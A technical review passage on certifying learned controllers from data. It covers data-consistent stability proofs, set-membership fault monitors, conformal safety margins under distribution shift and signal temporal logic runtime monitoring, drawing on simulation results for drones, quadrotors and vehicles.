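In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a network with two layers of 32 neurons balances a pendulum upright. The state consists of the angle and its rate of change, and there is one command, so three sufficiently varied steps of noise-free data determine $A$ and $B$ exactly. With such data, the test is equivalent to identifying the plant and then applying the existing model-based test, and the certified ellipse had an area of 1.76. They then allowed for disturbances in the recording and required stability for every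 plant consistent with the data. This reduced the area by a fifth, to 1.42, even though the disturbances were tiny. Their squares added up to at most $5\times10^{-7}$ in each state variable, so no single disturbance could move the angle by more than 0.0007 rad, or 0.04 degrees. The theorem guarantees a return to the target only if no disturbances occur in operation.

Recordings of the closed loop may not be varied enough for this method. If the controller were linear, its command would always be the same combination of the state variables, and no amount of data could separate the effect of $A$ from that of $B$. A smooth network is almost linear close to its target, so recordings made there have nearly the same problem. Zhang and colleagues leave a solution to future work, but note that an experiment with chosen commands can supply sufficiently varied data.

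Recordings of the plant alone are also enough to check a controller before it first runs. Wieler, Berberich and colleagues (2021) do this for linear controllers with one input and one output in *Data-Driven Controller Design via Finite-Horizon Dissipativity*. In a noise-free linear plant, every short trajectory is a weighted sum of shifted pieces of one sufficiently varied recording. They can therefore construct all closed-loop trajectories up to a chosen length and check a dissipativity condition for all of them by testing a single matrix. A recording of the plant, unlike a count of test flights, remains valid after the controller is updated, as long as the plant hasn't changed.

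### Stored costs as a certificate

For repeated tasks, the costs of past runs can form a certificate directly. Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2018), in *Simple Policy Evaluation for Data-Rich Iterative Tasks*, assume an unknown linear plant without disturbances and a store of past runs that all reached the target. Each stored state $x_i$ has a cost-to-go $J_i$, the total cost from that state to the end of its run. In a new state $x$, their controller solves

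$$Q(x)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\sum_i\lambda_iJ_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=x,\;\;\sum_i\lambda_i=1 .$$

The controller writes $x$ as a weighted average of stored states, choosing the weights that give the lowest average cost-to-go, $Q(x)$. It then applies the same weights to the stored commands. If $x$ is midway between two stored states with costs-to-go of 4 and 10, weighting them equally gives an average of 7. $Q(x)$ is lower than 7 if another combination of stored states gives a lower average.

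$Q(x)$ is an upper bound on what the rest of the run will cost. Because the plant is linear, the next state is the same weighted average of the stored next states. The cost $h$ of a step is convex, meaning that the cost of an average is never above the average of the costs. Together these facts give

$$Q(x_t)\ge h(x_t,u_t)+Q(x_{t+1}),$$

and adding up all the steps bounds the total cost by $Q(x_0)$. Suppose the next steps of the two stored runs cost 1 and 3. The new step then costs at most 2, and the bound for the remainder is at most $(3+7)/2=5$. If the step did cost 2 and $Q$ came out at 6, the plant could not be the one that produced the stored runs, so the certificate can raise an alarm after a single step.

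Rosolia and colleagues stored one optimal run of a simple simulated system and started their controller from ten other states. The bounds were between 14% and 32% above the actual costs. Adding these ten runs to the store tightened the bounds without improving the controller, but adding a second optimal run did improve it. They also drove a small race car with a version of the controller that uses only nearby stored states. It matched their model-based controller and computed its commands almost 30 times faster. The bound didn't apply to the car, because a car is nonlinear. It also doesn't apply to a neural network trained on the same runs, because the proof relies on averaging the commands.

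The argument fails under disturbances, because repeating an earlier command in a previously visited state may lead to a new and unsafe state. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019), by the same researchers, handles bounded disturbances but requires knowing $A$, $B$ and the set of possible disturbances. Even then, its cost bound covers only a run in which no disturbance occurs.

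### Data that no consistent system could produce

Suppose the certified drone later moves from 1 m to only 0.95 m. This step requires $a$ to be between 0.85 and 1.05, but the data from the earlier flight allow only 0.75 to 0.80. No value of $a$ fits the whole record, so the closed loop has changed, a gust has exceeded 0.1 m, or the system was never linear. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the set of consistent systems becomes empty gives no false alarms as long as the assumptions hold, so operators can check it at every step without correcting for repeated testing.

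An alarm of this kind shows that at least one assumption behind the certificate is false, but it does not mean that a failure will follow. For example, a drone with $a=0.9$ is still stable.

The monitor can also miss faults. If $a$ rises to 0.9, the drone moves from 1 m to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0 m, depending on the gust. Only a distance above 0.9 m triggers the alarm. The monitor is guaranteed to detect this fault in one step only if the drone starts more than 2 m from its path.

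Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study when a monitor is certain to detect a fault. For systems that switch between several linear modes, software searches for a combination of states, modes, noise and parameters that could have produced the recent data. If none exists, the data are abnormal. This search needs no model of possible faults. When a particular fault has a model, it is "$T$-detectable" if the healthy and faulty systems can never produce the same $T$ steps of data. The monitor then needs to examine only the latest $T$ steps, and it will detect a permanent fault within $T$ steps of its onset. Such a $T$ may not exist, as with the weakened drone, because in calm air a healthy drone and a faulty one could both stay exactly on the path forever. Harirchi and Ozay also note that methods that enlarge the set to simplify the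 calculation keep the guarantee against false alarms but may miss more faults.

Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024), in *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, measured this effect on a simulated ship with three thrusters. They know the ship's nonlinear equations but not the effectiveness of each thruster, which ranges from 0 to 1. Every measurement excludes some combinations of effectiveness values, and if none remain, there is a fault. At 20 seconds, they cut the right thruster to 20% effectiveness. The alarm came 0.56 seconds later with a close-fitting description of the set of remaining combinations, and 1 second later with a simple box. The monitor can also locate the fault by building a new set from fresh data after the alarm. If the old and new ranges for one thruster don't overlap, that thruster must be faulty.

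They also ran a healthy ship with a version that ignored sensor noise, and that version's set became empty several times. Each was a false alarm caused by wrongly assuming there was no noise.

### What the proof depends on

A noise bound can be wrong without the data contradicting it. Suppose a drone's controller does nothing, so that $a=1$, while wind happens to blow the drone towards its path by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 m. Its distances from the path would be 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 m, exactly as in the certified flight. Only the assumption that gusts stay below 0.1 m rules out this explanation, and the recorded distances can't confirm that assumption.

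Such a bound easily fails, as one set of simulations shows. Kristović and colleagues drew their disturbances from a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper limit, and assumed that the total over 20 steps would be at most 1.35 times its expected value in every direction. With two disturbance components, at least a quarter of random recordings would violate this assumption. They checked that their own recordings satisfied it, but this check is possible only in simulation, where the disturbances are known.

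Linearity is just as hard to guarantee. Zhang and colleagues simulated a linearised pendulum, in which the pull of gravity grows in proportion to the angle. For a real pendulum one metre long and leaning by 0.5 rad, the difference between the linearised and actual pull would change the speed by 0.004 rad/s at each step, more than five times the largest disturbance within their noise bound.

Sensor errors differ because an error in $x$ is multiplied by the unknown $a$ in the equation. If each distance can be off by up to 5 cm, the range of possible values of $a$ for the drone widens to between 0.68 and 0.85. In several dimensions, the set of systems consistent with the data is no longer convex, and the usual matrix S-lemma fails. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, derived a replacement that doesn't need convexity.

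The strongest guarantees require the most restrictive assumptions. In *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data*, Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin (2026) compute a controller and an ellipsoid that the state can't leave under any permitted disturbance. They also prove that the controller is within a chosen tolerance of the best of its type. For these results they need exact arithmetic and exact measurements, including of every disturbance during data collection. They acknowledge that such data would also determine all the system's matrices exactly.

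Engineers who don't know a noise bound can estimate one from calibration runs using a conformal threshold, much as Hsu and Tsukamoto did for model error. The certificate is then probabilistic again and requires the runs to be exchangeable.

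## What happens to a certificate when the distribution shifts

Conformal thresholds and binomial bounds apply to new runs only if those runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. A change in the environment can shift the distribution, for example when a drone certified in offices starts flying in greenhouses. A change of controller can also shift it, because a new controller can take the same drone to positions and speeds that rarely occur in the old records. A certificate can fail even without a shift, because the steps within a run depend on each other and a bound calibrated on individual steps doesn't automatically cover a whole run.

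### Why old records are not enough

Suppose the drone is certified to have a near-miss rate of at most 5%. The records behind the certificate are the same whether the drone next flies in offices or in greenhouses, so any bound calculated from them alone is also the same. To hold after every possible shift, the bound would have to hold even in a building made up entirely of rooms where the drone has a near miss. The near-miss rate there is 100%, so the bound would have to be 100% too, unless no such rooms exist.

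Certificates that cover every system consistent with the data come closest to this exception. They hold from every start state, so a shift in the start states does not invalidate them. But they assume that the system's equations and the limit on gusts stay the same.

A useful certificate for new conditions needs some information about those conditions, such as a set of new runs, a measurement like traffic density, or a limit on how much has changed. The cost-based detector of Farid and colleagues uses new runs to detect that conditions have become worse, but it doesn't provide a new certificate.

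### A 95% margin that covered 3%

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much damage a change of controller can do. They trained simulated robots by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and placed a safety filter between each trained policy and its robot. At every step, the filter replaces the policy's command with the closest one that a learned model predicts to be safe. The model is of a type named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. It extends the state with nonlinear functions of itself, and the longer vector $z$ then follows a nearly linear equation, $z_{t+1}\approx Az_t+Bu_t$. Safety means keeping a barrier function $h(z)=c^\top z+d$ from becoming negative, and the filter requires

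$$h(Az_t+Bu_t)\ge(1-\eta)\,h(z_t)+\rho .$$

For example, let $h$ be a quadrotor's height above its permitted minimum, and let $\eta=0.5$. If $h$ is 2 m, its predicted value one step later must be at least 1 m plus the margin $\rho$, which allows for errors in the model. Kushwaha and Biron followed the usual practice of setting $\rho$ to cover the error on 95% of held-out steps, all of which came from the policy that had collected the data.

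The margin covered far fewer steps for the policies produced by training. The table's two columns under "little variation" are for models identified in the common way, from a policy's own commands plus a little random noise. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit.

| Task | Little variation: median coverage | Little variation: lowest | More variation: median coverage | More variation: lowest |
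|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | below 1% | 53% | 2% |

Coverage fell as a policy's commands moved further from those of the policy that collected the data. On the two hovering tasks, the rank correlations between this distance and coverage were −0.90 and −0.80.

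The cause was too little variation in the recorded commands that was independent of the state. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the commands had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so only about 3% of the commands' variance was independent of the state. In one dimension, for example, suppose the true system is $x^+=x+u$ and all the data come from the controller $u=-0.2x$. Every recorded step satisfies $x^+=0.8x$. The model $x^+=0.8x$, in which the command has no effect, fits these data perfectly, and so does $x^+=1.2x+2u$. A margin calibrated on the same data would be zero for either model. But if a new controller applies $u=-0.5x$, the true next state is $0.5x$, while the two models predict $0.8x$ and $0.2x$.

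Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with closed-loop recordings of their pendulum. In the 3D quadrotor model of Kushwaha and Biron, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate had the wrong sign, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down. Coverage was still close to 95% near the policy that collected the data.

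Kushwaha and Biron tried three changes on the hovering tasks. The most useful was collecting new data with stronger noise, 0.3 instead of 0.02. The motor errors shrank to 0.1% in two dimensions and to at most 25% in three. For the 3D policies farthest from the collecting policy, coverage rose from 17–52% to 83–98%. In two dimensions, it rose from at most 4% to between 18% and 96%, so some policies remained badly covered. Stronger noise also made a few episodes diverge. In one of them, the yaw angle jumped from one end of its scale to the other, and this single step distorted the entire model until Kushwaha and Biron treated angles as points on a circle.

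Recalibrating the margin on data from the new policy, without improving the model, restored the coverage but didn't solve the problem, because the margins became 5 to 13 times larger. In one case, the largest correction the motors could make in a step was only 0.71 times the margin, so the filter often could not have met its condition. Identifying a new model from the new policy's data worked, with 96% coverage on held-out episodes.

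Low coverage doesn't always lead to accidents. An error larger than the margin matters only if the robot is close to a limit, and the quadrotors trained with the SAC algorithm were that close on at most 3% of their steps. Walker was close to its speed limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%.

High coverage, however, doesn't guarantee a safe run. A run with 300 steps and eight constraints has 2,400 chances for an error to exceed its margin. If we bound the total probability by adding up the individual probabilities, keeping it below 5% allows each only 1 in 48,000. By the conformal formula, this requires at least 47,999 exchangeable errors for calibration, and errors from a different policy aren't exchangeable. For these two reasons, Kushwaha and Biron withdrew the safety theorems based on such margins that appeared in earlier versions of the paper.

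### Testing margins in a fixed order

Since the margin changes the controller's behaviour, Kushwaha and Biron test the two together. Before collecting any test data, they choose the acceptable risk $\varepsilon$, the error probability $\delta$, a number of episodes $n$, and a decreasing list of scales $\kappa_1>\kappa_2>\dots$ by which to multiply the margin. At each scale in turn, they run $n$ new episodes, count the unsafe ones and calculate the p-value of the binomial test for a risk of $\varepsilon$ or more. They stop at the first scale whose p-value is above $\delta$ and keep the last one that passed. Their theorem states that

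$$\Pr\big(\text{the procedure returns a scale with a risk above }\varepsilon\big)\le\delta .$$

The procedure can return a scale whose true risk is above $\varepsilon$ only if the first such scale on the list passes its test. On fresh episodes this has probability at most $\delta$, so $\delta$ doesn't have to be divided among the scales. The theorem assumes nothing about the model, how steps depend on each other, or whether larger margins are safer, but it does require independent episodes and a fixed controller.

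Kushwaha and Biron used $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, 300 episodes per scale and the scales 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. A scale passes if at most eight of its episodes are unsafe. They tested 80 policies, trained with two learning algorithms on eight tasks, with five runs for each combination, and certified 68. None of the 68 was unsafe in more than 4% of 200 further episodes. The other 12 were quadrotor policies trained with the PPO algorithm, on tasks where the average risk was about 3% or 7%. A policy with a true risk of 3% passes a single test only about 45% of the time, so 300 episodes are too few to certify it reliably.

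The results also show that the original margins were a poor guide. All 30 SAC policies for the quadrotors and for a cart balancing a pole passed with no margin, but for the running robots the original margin was usually too small. With the margin from training, 80% of the SAC Walker's episodes and 28% of the SAC HalfCheetah's were unsafe. Margins one to four times as large reduced both figures to 0.1%, but Walker's task score fell from 2,546 to 318, because the certified robots stay safe largely by moving slowly. The sequence certified all 20 running policies, whereas a single 200-episode test of the training margin would have certified only 6.

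The order in which the scales are tested can also make certification fail. On the cart, a margin eight times the original made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed the first test and the smaller margins were never tried. Kushwaha and Biron then fixed a second order, 1, 0.5 and 0, and certified all 20 cart policies on fresh episodes. Because they chose this order after seeing the first one fail, the error probability for the whole procedure is $2\delta$, or 10%. Testing all six scales takes 1,800 episodes, or 30 hours at one minute per episode, and on real hardware the unsafe episodes could be crashes.

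"Unsafe" counts only violations of the limits the filter enforces. For the 3D quadrotor following a path, the filter enforced only the minimum height. The SAC policies never went below it in the ordinary tests, but they broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, on 12.6% of steps.

None of these certificates covers a change in the robot itself. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, the share of unsafe episodes for the SAC policies rose from 0 to 100% on both 3D tasks. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the hovering level, so the extra weight used up half of the thrust available above that level. A filter with the simulator's exact equations for the original quadrotor also failed in every episode, so errors in the learned model did not cause the failures.

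Testers who anticipate such a change can include it in the certifying episodes. Kushwaha and Biron repeated the test with each episode drawn at random from six scenarios, including a heavier quadrotor, a lighter one and a delay in the commands. They certified 19 of the 20 SAC quadrotor policies, mostly with larger margins in three dimensions. With these margins, between 0 and 16% of the heavier 3D quadrotor's episodes were still unsafe. The certificate limits only the average risk over the six scenarios, so a policy that fails in a quarter of the heavy episodes and in no others meets the 5% limit with an average risk of 4.2%. An operator who always carries the extra weight would face a risk of 25%.

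### Reweighting the old runs

When the mix of situations changes but each situation still produces the same results, old runs can be given new weights. Suppose 80% of the rooms in the old distribution were open and 20% cluttered, and the drone now moves to a building with equal numbers of each. Open rooms are $0.5/0.8=0.625$ times as common as before, and cluttered ones $0.5/0.2=2.5$ times. These likelihood ratios, $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, are the weights. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

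$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})}\ge1-\varepsilon ,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of run $i$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

In the earlier example with 99 flights, the 95% threshold was a cost of 0.38. If 20 of the flights were in cluttered rooms, including the six with the highest costs, reweighting raises the threshold to 0.55, the second-highest cost.

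The new distribution must contain only situations that were also in the old one. If no old room had a glass door, no weight can make up for the missing flights. The scores must also depend on the situation in the same way as before. Wind violates this condition because it worsens the score of a flight through a room that looks the same.

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of usable data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, measure this with the effective sample size,

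$$\frac{\left(\sum_iw_i\right)^2}{\sum_iw_i^2}.$$

It is 63 for the 99 flights, and if every room in the new building were cluttered, it would be 20.

The exact likelihood ratio for whole trajectories is unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing how far a trajectory is from its nearest neighbours in the old data and in a small sample from deployment. They clip extreme weights to keep the calculation stable, but the guarantee holds only for the exact ratio. Their formula also omits $w(x_{\text{new}})$, which makes little difference with many runs but is part of the exact guarantee. In tests on classifying the movements of ships and a robot arm, weighted and unweighted calibration gave almost the same results. They suggest this is because they had already adapted the classifier to deployment data, so the tests provide little evidence that weighting helps.

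### Allowing for the worst nearby distribution

An engineer who can't estimate the new distribution may still be able to limit its distance from the old one. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$,

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx,$$

is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If the distance is at most $d$, the worst possible shift moves a share $d$ of the runs from below the threshold to above it. A threshold with coverage $\beta$ under the old distribution then keeps a coverage of at least

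$$g(\beta)=\max(0,\beta-d).$$

With $d=0.03$, a coverage of 95% becomes 92%. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) calibrate at a higher level so that the desired coverage remains after the worst permitted shift. Their method also works with other measures of distance.

To keep the 95% guarantee when $d=0.03$, the threshold must be set at the 98% level, which takes at least 49 calibration runs instead of 19. With the 99 flights, the threshold becomes the 98th smallest cost, which is again 0.55. Once $d$ reaches 0.05, the level would have to be 100%, and no finite threshold exists. If one in ten rooms in the new building is of a kind missing from the old data, $d$ is already at least 0.1.

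The guarantee after a shift depends heavily on which distributions are compared. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the recorded height of an F-16 has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the old distribution and 3.5 feet in the new one. The total variation distance is about 0.07 at a single moment, but about 0.74 over the 106 moments of the whole trajectory, because more measurements make the two noise levels easier to tell apart. With the larger distance, a threshold guaranteed at 95% under the old distribution would be guaranteed at only 21% under the new one. However, the bound needs only the distance between the score distributions, which is never larger than the distance between the trajectory distributions and may be much smaller. The old runs contain no information about this distance, so Zhao and colleagues assume a limit on it.

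### Synthetic runs for the observed conditions

Sometimes a measurable quantity indicates how the conditions have changed. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider a vehicle among pedestrians and other cars that behave differently depending on traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model to produce trajectories for a given value $\eta$ of such a quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures $\eta$, generates synthetic trajectories for it, and uses them to calibrate how far the other road users may be from their predicted positions.

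Synthetic runs cost little, so sampling error is no longer the main problem. The error of the generator remains, however many runs it produces. If its scores are within a total variation distance of 0.03 of the real ones, then even with a million synthetic runs a 95% threshold guarantees only 92%. Rahaman and colleagues therefore raise the threshold:

$$C^{\text{rob}}=C+\Delta(r;R_1,\dots,R_K).$$

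Here $C$ is the ordinary conformal threshold from the synthetic scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, and the correction $\Delta$ depends on an assumed limit $r$ on the generator's error. The distance measure allows every score to be off by a small amount and a small share of scores to be off by any amount.

In simulations with several moving agents, their planner committed fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a single fixed dataset. They also found the correction was still needed when the synthetic data were close to the real data. The method depends on $\eta$ capturing the factors that affect how agents behave. If pedestrians also behave differently in the rain and $\eta$ measures only traffic density, the generator produces pedestrians who behave as they would in dry weather, and the threshold may be too low.

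### Limiting each update of the controller

An engineer who changes the controller can at least choose the size of the change. Hsu and Tsukamoto assumed that the runs used to set their margin were exchangeable with runs of the controller that used that margin. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which relying on this assumption makes a safe controller unsafe.

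The state $x$ must stay above zero. The model is $\dot x=u$, but the true system is $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, so the model has the direction of the command wrong, as it did for the quadrotor's fourth motor. The calibration controller always applies $u=-0.3$. This pushes $x$ upwards, and every run is safe. The model's errors in these runs are large, and the conformal threshold at the 90% level is $r=1.34$. A filter with this margin requires

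$$u\ge1.34-0.5x$$

to push $x$ away from zero. In reality, this pushes $x$ towards zero, and the larger the margin, the harder the push. From any start between 0 and 1, the system becomes unsafe within about 0.63 time units. The calibration was correct for the old controller, but the model error exceeds the margin in every run of the new one.

To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how much an update can increase the model error. Let $q_j$ be the conformal threshold from runs of the current controller $\pi_j$. The next margin must satisfy

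$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\| ,$$

where the last factor is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands in any state of the operating region. The constant $\beta_T$ limits how much a change in the commands can change the largest model error in a run of length $T$. Since the new controller itself depends on $r_{j+1}$, the margin appears on both sides. If $\kappa$ is a limit on how much the error can change per unit of change in the margin, and $\kappa<1$, the smallest solution is

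$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}&\text{if }q_j<r_j,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa}&\text{if }q_j\ge r_j.\end{cases}$$

For example, with a current margin of 1 and $\kappa=0.3$, the next margin is 0.85 if $q_j=0.8$ and 1.29 if $q_j=1.2$.

Unlike testing on fresh episodes, this rule gives a certificate before the new controller has run. However, computing $\beta_T$ requires known limits on how fast the true system and the model can vary, and $\beta_T$ grows exponentially with the length of the run. If nearby states can move apart at a rate of 1 per second, the distance between them can grow by a factor of 160,000 in 12 seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta_T$ from data instead, which lowers the certificate's confidence.

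In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a target coverage of 90%, a margin calibrated once covered the model error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating after each update covered it in 87.2% of runs without the rule's extra term and 99.8% with it. No run hit an obstacle under any of the three methods, so the experiment tests the guarantee on the model error more than it tests safety.

A new controller can also change the environment. For example, a pedestrian may stop if a car approaches slowly and step back if it accelerates. An earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), applies the same kind of rule to the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual path. If the car keeps a smaller distance, the pedestrian reacts more strongly, which can make that distance invalid.

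In a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor does not account for this. They ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it, with a coverage target of 90%. When they recalibrated without the correction, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early updates and recovered only after the plans stopped changing. When they calibrated only once, it stayed near zero. The corrected rule met the target while reducing the initial safety distance, which had to be large enough for the first plan to be safe. In a second test with quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions. They explain that the surrounding quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour.

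### Dependent steps within a run

Treating each run as one data point avoids the problem of dependent steps, but some planners need an error bound for each step. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give recorded steps more weight the closer they are to the planned state and command. Their weights, $\tilde w_i$, express a judgement about which data are relevant and don't have to be likelihood ratios. The guarantee for one planned step is

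$$\Pr(\text{the error is within the bound})\ge1-\varepsilon-\sum_i\tilde w_i\,d_{\text{TV}}(S^i,S).$$

Here $S$ is the joint distribution of all the scores, including the new one, and $S^i$ is the same distribution with the new score and score $i$ swapped. If the scores are exchangeable, the two distributions are identical and the last term is zero. Otherwise, the term accounts for the coverage lost because the data don't quite match. The distances are usually unknown, so this loss usually can't be calculated from the formula.

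If the plan leads far from the data, the weights of the recorded steps become small and the bound becomes very large. For instance, if 99 recorded steps each have a weight of 0.1 relative to the new one, the new step accounts for 9% of the total weight, so no finite bound can reach 95%. This is reasonable because the data contain too little information about that state.

Srinivasan and colleagues bound the error probability of a $T$-step run by adding up the error probabilities of its steps. This bound holds however the errors depend on each other, but it grows quickly. Even with no other losses, a 1% error probability per step guarantees only an 80% chance that a 20-step run has no errors. They also add a term for each step because the robot may deviate from its planned state.

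### Adapting the margin during operation

All of these repairs rely on an assumption about the shift or on a batch of new runs. Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither. It changes the margin after every step, depending on whether the margin covered the latest error. Let $m_t=1$ if the error exceeded the margin and $m_t=0$ otherwise. For a target of 95%, Kushwaha and Biron use

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+\gamma\,(m_t-0.05).$$

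A miss raises the margin by $0.95\gamma$, and a covered step lowers it by $0.05\gamma$, so the two balance if one step in twenty is a miss. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t=0.05+\frac{\rho_{T+1}-\rho_1}{\gamma T}.$$

If the margin stays within a fixed range, the last term tends to zero and the long-run share of misses is 5%. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any shift and any dependence between steps.

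The method guarantees only the average miss rate. A car could have no misses in good weather and all of them in one snowstorm, and still average 5%. The adjustment can also be slow. Kushwaha and Biron used $\gamma=0.00005$, so raising the margin by 0.1 takes about 2,100 misses in a row. A larger $\gamma$ raises the margin faster after misses, but also shrinks it faster during periods without them.

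They used this rule while training the running robots, whose ground contact the Koopman model described poorly, and then froze the margin. Walker exceeded its speed limit on 2.4% of steps, compared with 31.9% when they kept the original calibrated margin throughout. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.0% and 72.3%. Yet Walker's violations were spread over so many runs that 80% of its episodes in the certification tests contained at least one. To certify whole episodes, Kushwaha and Biron had to leave the adaptation off, because the binomial test applies only to a fixed controller.

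## Predicting during a run whether it will meet its specification

A certificate for a fixed controller gives every run the same failure probability, but the first part of a run usually contains more information about how it will end. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated process that meets its specification in half of its runs. A neural network given the first 100 time steps of a run can predict with much more confidence whether that run will meet the specification. The paper's monitor uses such predictions to warn of a failure before it happens, which requires a precise specification and a margin for prediction errors.

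### A number for how well a run does

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, and its operators add the timing. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every time from $a$ to $b$", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some time from $a$ to $b$". If a drone's flight lasts 300 steps and $d$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle, the clearance requirement becomes

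$$\varphi=G_{[0,300]}(d\ge250\text{ mm}).$$

The robustness $\rho$ of a run measures how far the run is from breaking the formula, or how badly it breaks it. For the basic statement $d\ge250$, it is $d-250$. "And" and "always" take the smallest value of their parts, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. For the drone this gives

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-250).$$

A run with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. For example, a flight whose closest approach to any obstacle is 310 mm has a robustness of 60 mm, and one whose closest approach is 200 mm has a robustness of −50 mm.

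The same rules work for more complicated requirements. One formula that Lindemann and colleagues use for a simulated car is

$$G_{[10,\infty)}\Big(|e|\ge1.25\;\Rightarrow\;F_{[0,5]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(|e|\le1.25)\Big),$$

where $e$ is the car's deviation from the centre of its lane. After the first ten seconds, a car that strays too far must, within five seconds, begin a five-second period closer to the centre. If a formula combines different quantities, such as a distance and a speed, the smallest value depends on the units, so engineers have to choose a sensible scale for each.

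### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the drone has completed 100 of its 300 steps. The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, train a network on recorded flights to predict the last 200 steps from the first 100.
2. Take 99 other flights, cut each one off at step 100, and let the network predict the rest.
3. Subtract each flight's actual robustness from its predicted robustness. If the network predicted 150 mm and the flight achieved 90 mm, the score is 60 mm. Positive scores mean that the prediction was too optimistic.
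4. Find the conformal threshold $C$ of these scores, which for 95% is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 80 mm.
5. In the new flight, subtract $C$ from the predicted robustness, and raise an alarm unless the result is positive.

If the network predicts that the drone will come no closer than 360 mm, the predicted robustness is 110 mm. The lower bound is 30 mm, so there is no alarm. If it predicts 300 mm, the lower bound is −30 mm and the monitor raises an alarm, although the prediction itself meets the requirement. With $x$ for the actual run and $\hat x$ for the predicted one, the guarantee is

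$$\Pr\big(\rho(x)\ge\rho(\hat x)-C\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

The guarantee holds for any predictor, but it doesn't limit false alarms, which are alarms in flights that would have kept their distance. A poor predictor makes $C$ larger and causes more false alarms.

The monitor misses a failure when the lower bound is positive but the robustness is not. This happens in at most 5% of all flights, but the monitor can still miss more than 5% of the failures. For example, if the drone has a near miss in 4% of its flights, a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies the guarantee. To be sure of catching 90% of these near misses, the operator needs $\delta=0.004$, which takes at least 249 calibration flights.

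The guarantee applies to a single check at a fixed time, here step 100. An operator could repeat the check at every later step, with a separate threshold for each. This can't increase the number of missed failures, because one alarm is enough to catch a failure. But it creates more chances for a false alarm, and the probability that at least one of the lower bounds is wrong can be well above 5%.

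Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that pulls up to avoid the ground. At one fixed moment, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds, so a warning could come at most two seconds early. After calibration on 5,680 flights with $\delta=0.05$, the lower bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs each, and the bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, depending on the controller and the formula.

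Missed failures were rarer than wrong bounds. There were none in the F-16 tests and at most two per hundred runs in the car tests. However, Lindemann and colleagues don't report how many runs caused an alarm, and a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would miss no failures.

### The cost of covering 200 steps

The direct method gives one number for the whole formula, which doesn't show what is likely to go wrong. The indirect method calibrates the predicted states instead. For each future step $\tau$, it finds a radius $C_\tau$ around the predicted state and assumes the worst state within that radius. Suppose the network predicts that the drone will be 300 mm from an obstacle at step 180, where the radius is 70 mm. The worst-case distance is 230 mm, and the operator can see when the drone might come too close and to which obstacle.

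For this to work, all 200 radii have to be large enough at once. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this by adding up the error probabilities of the steps, which is known as a union bound. To keep the sum at 5%, each step may have an error probability of only $0.05/200=0.00025$. With $N$ calibration runs, a finite threshold then requires

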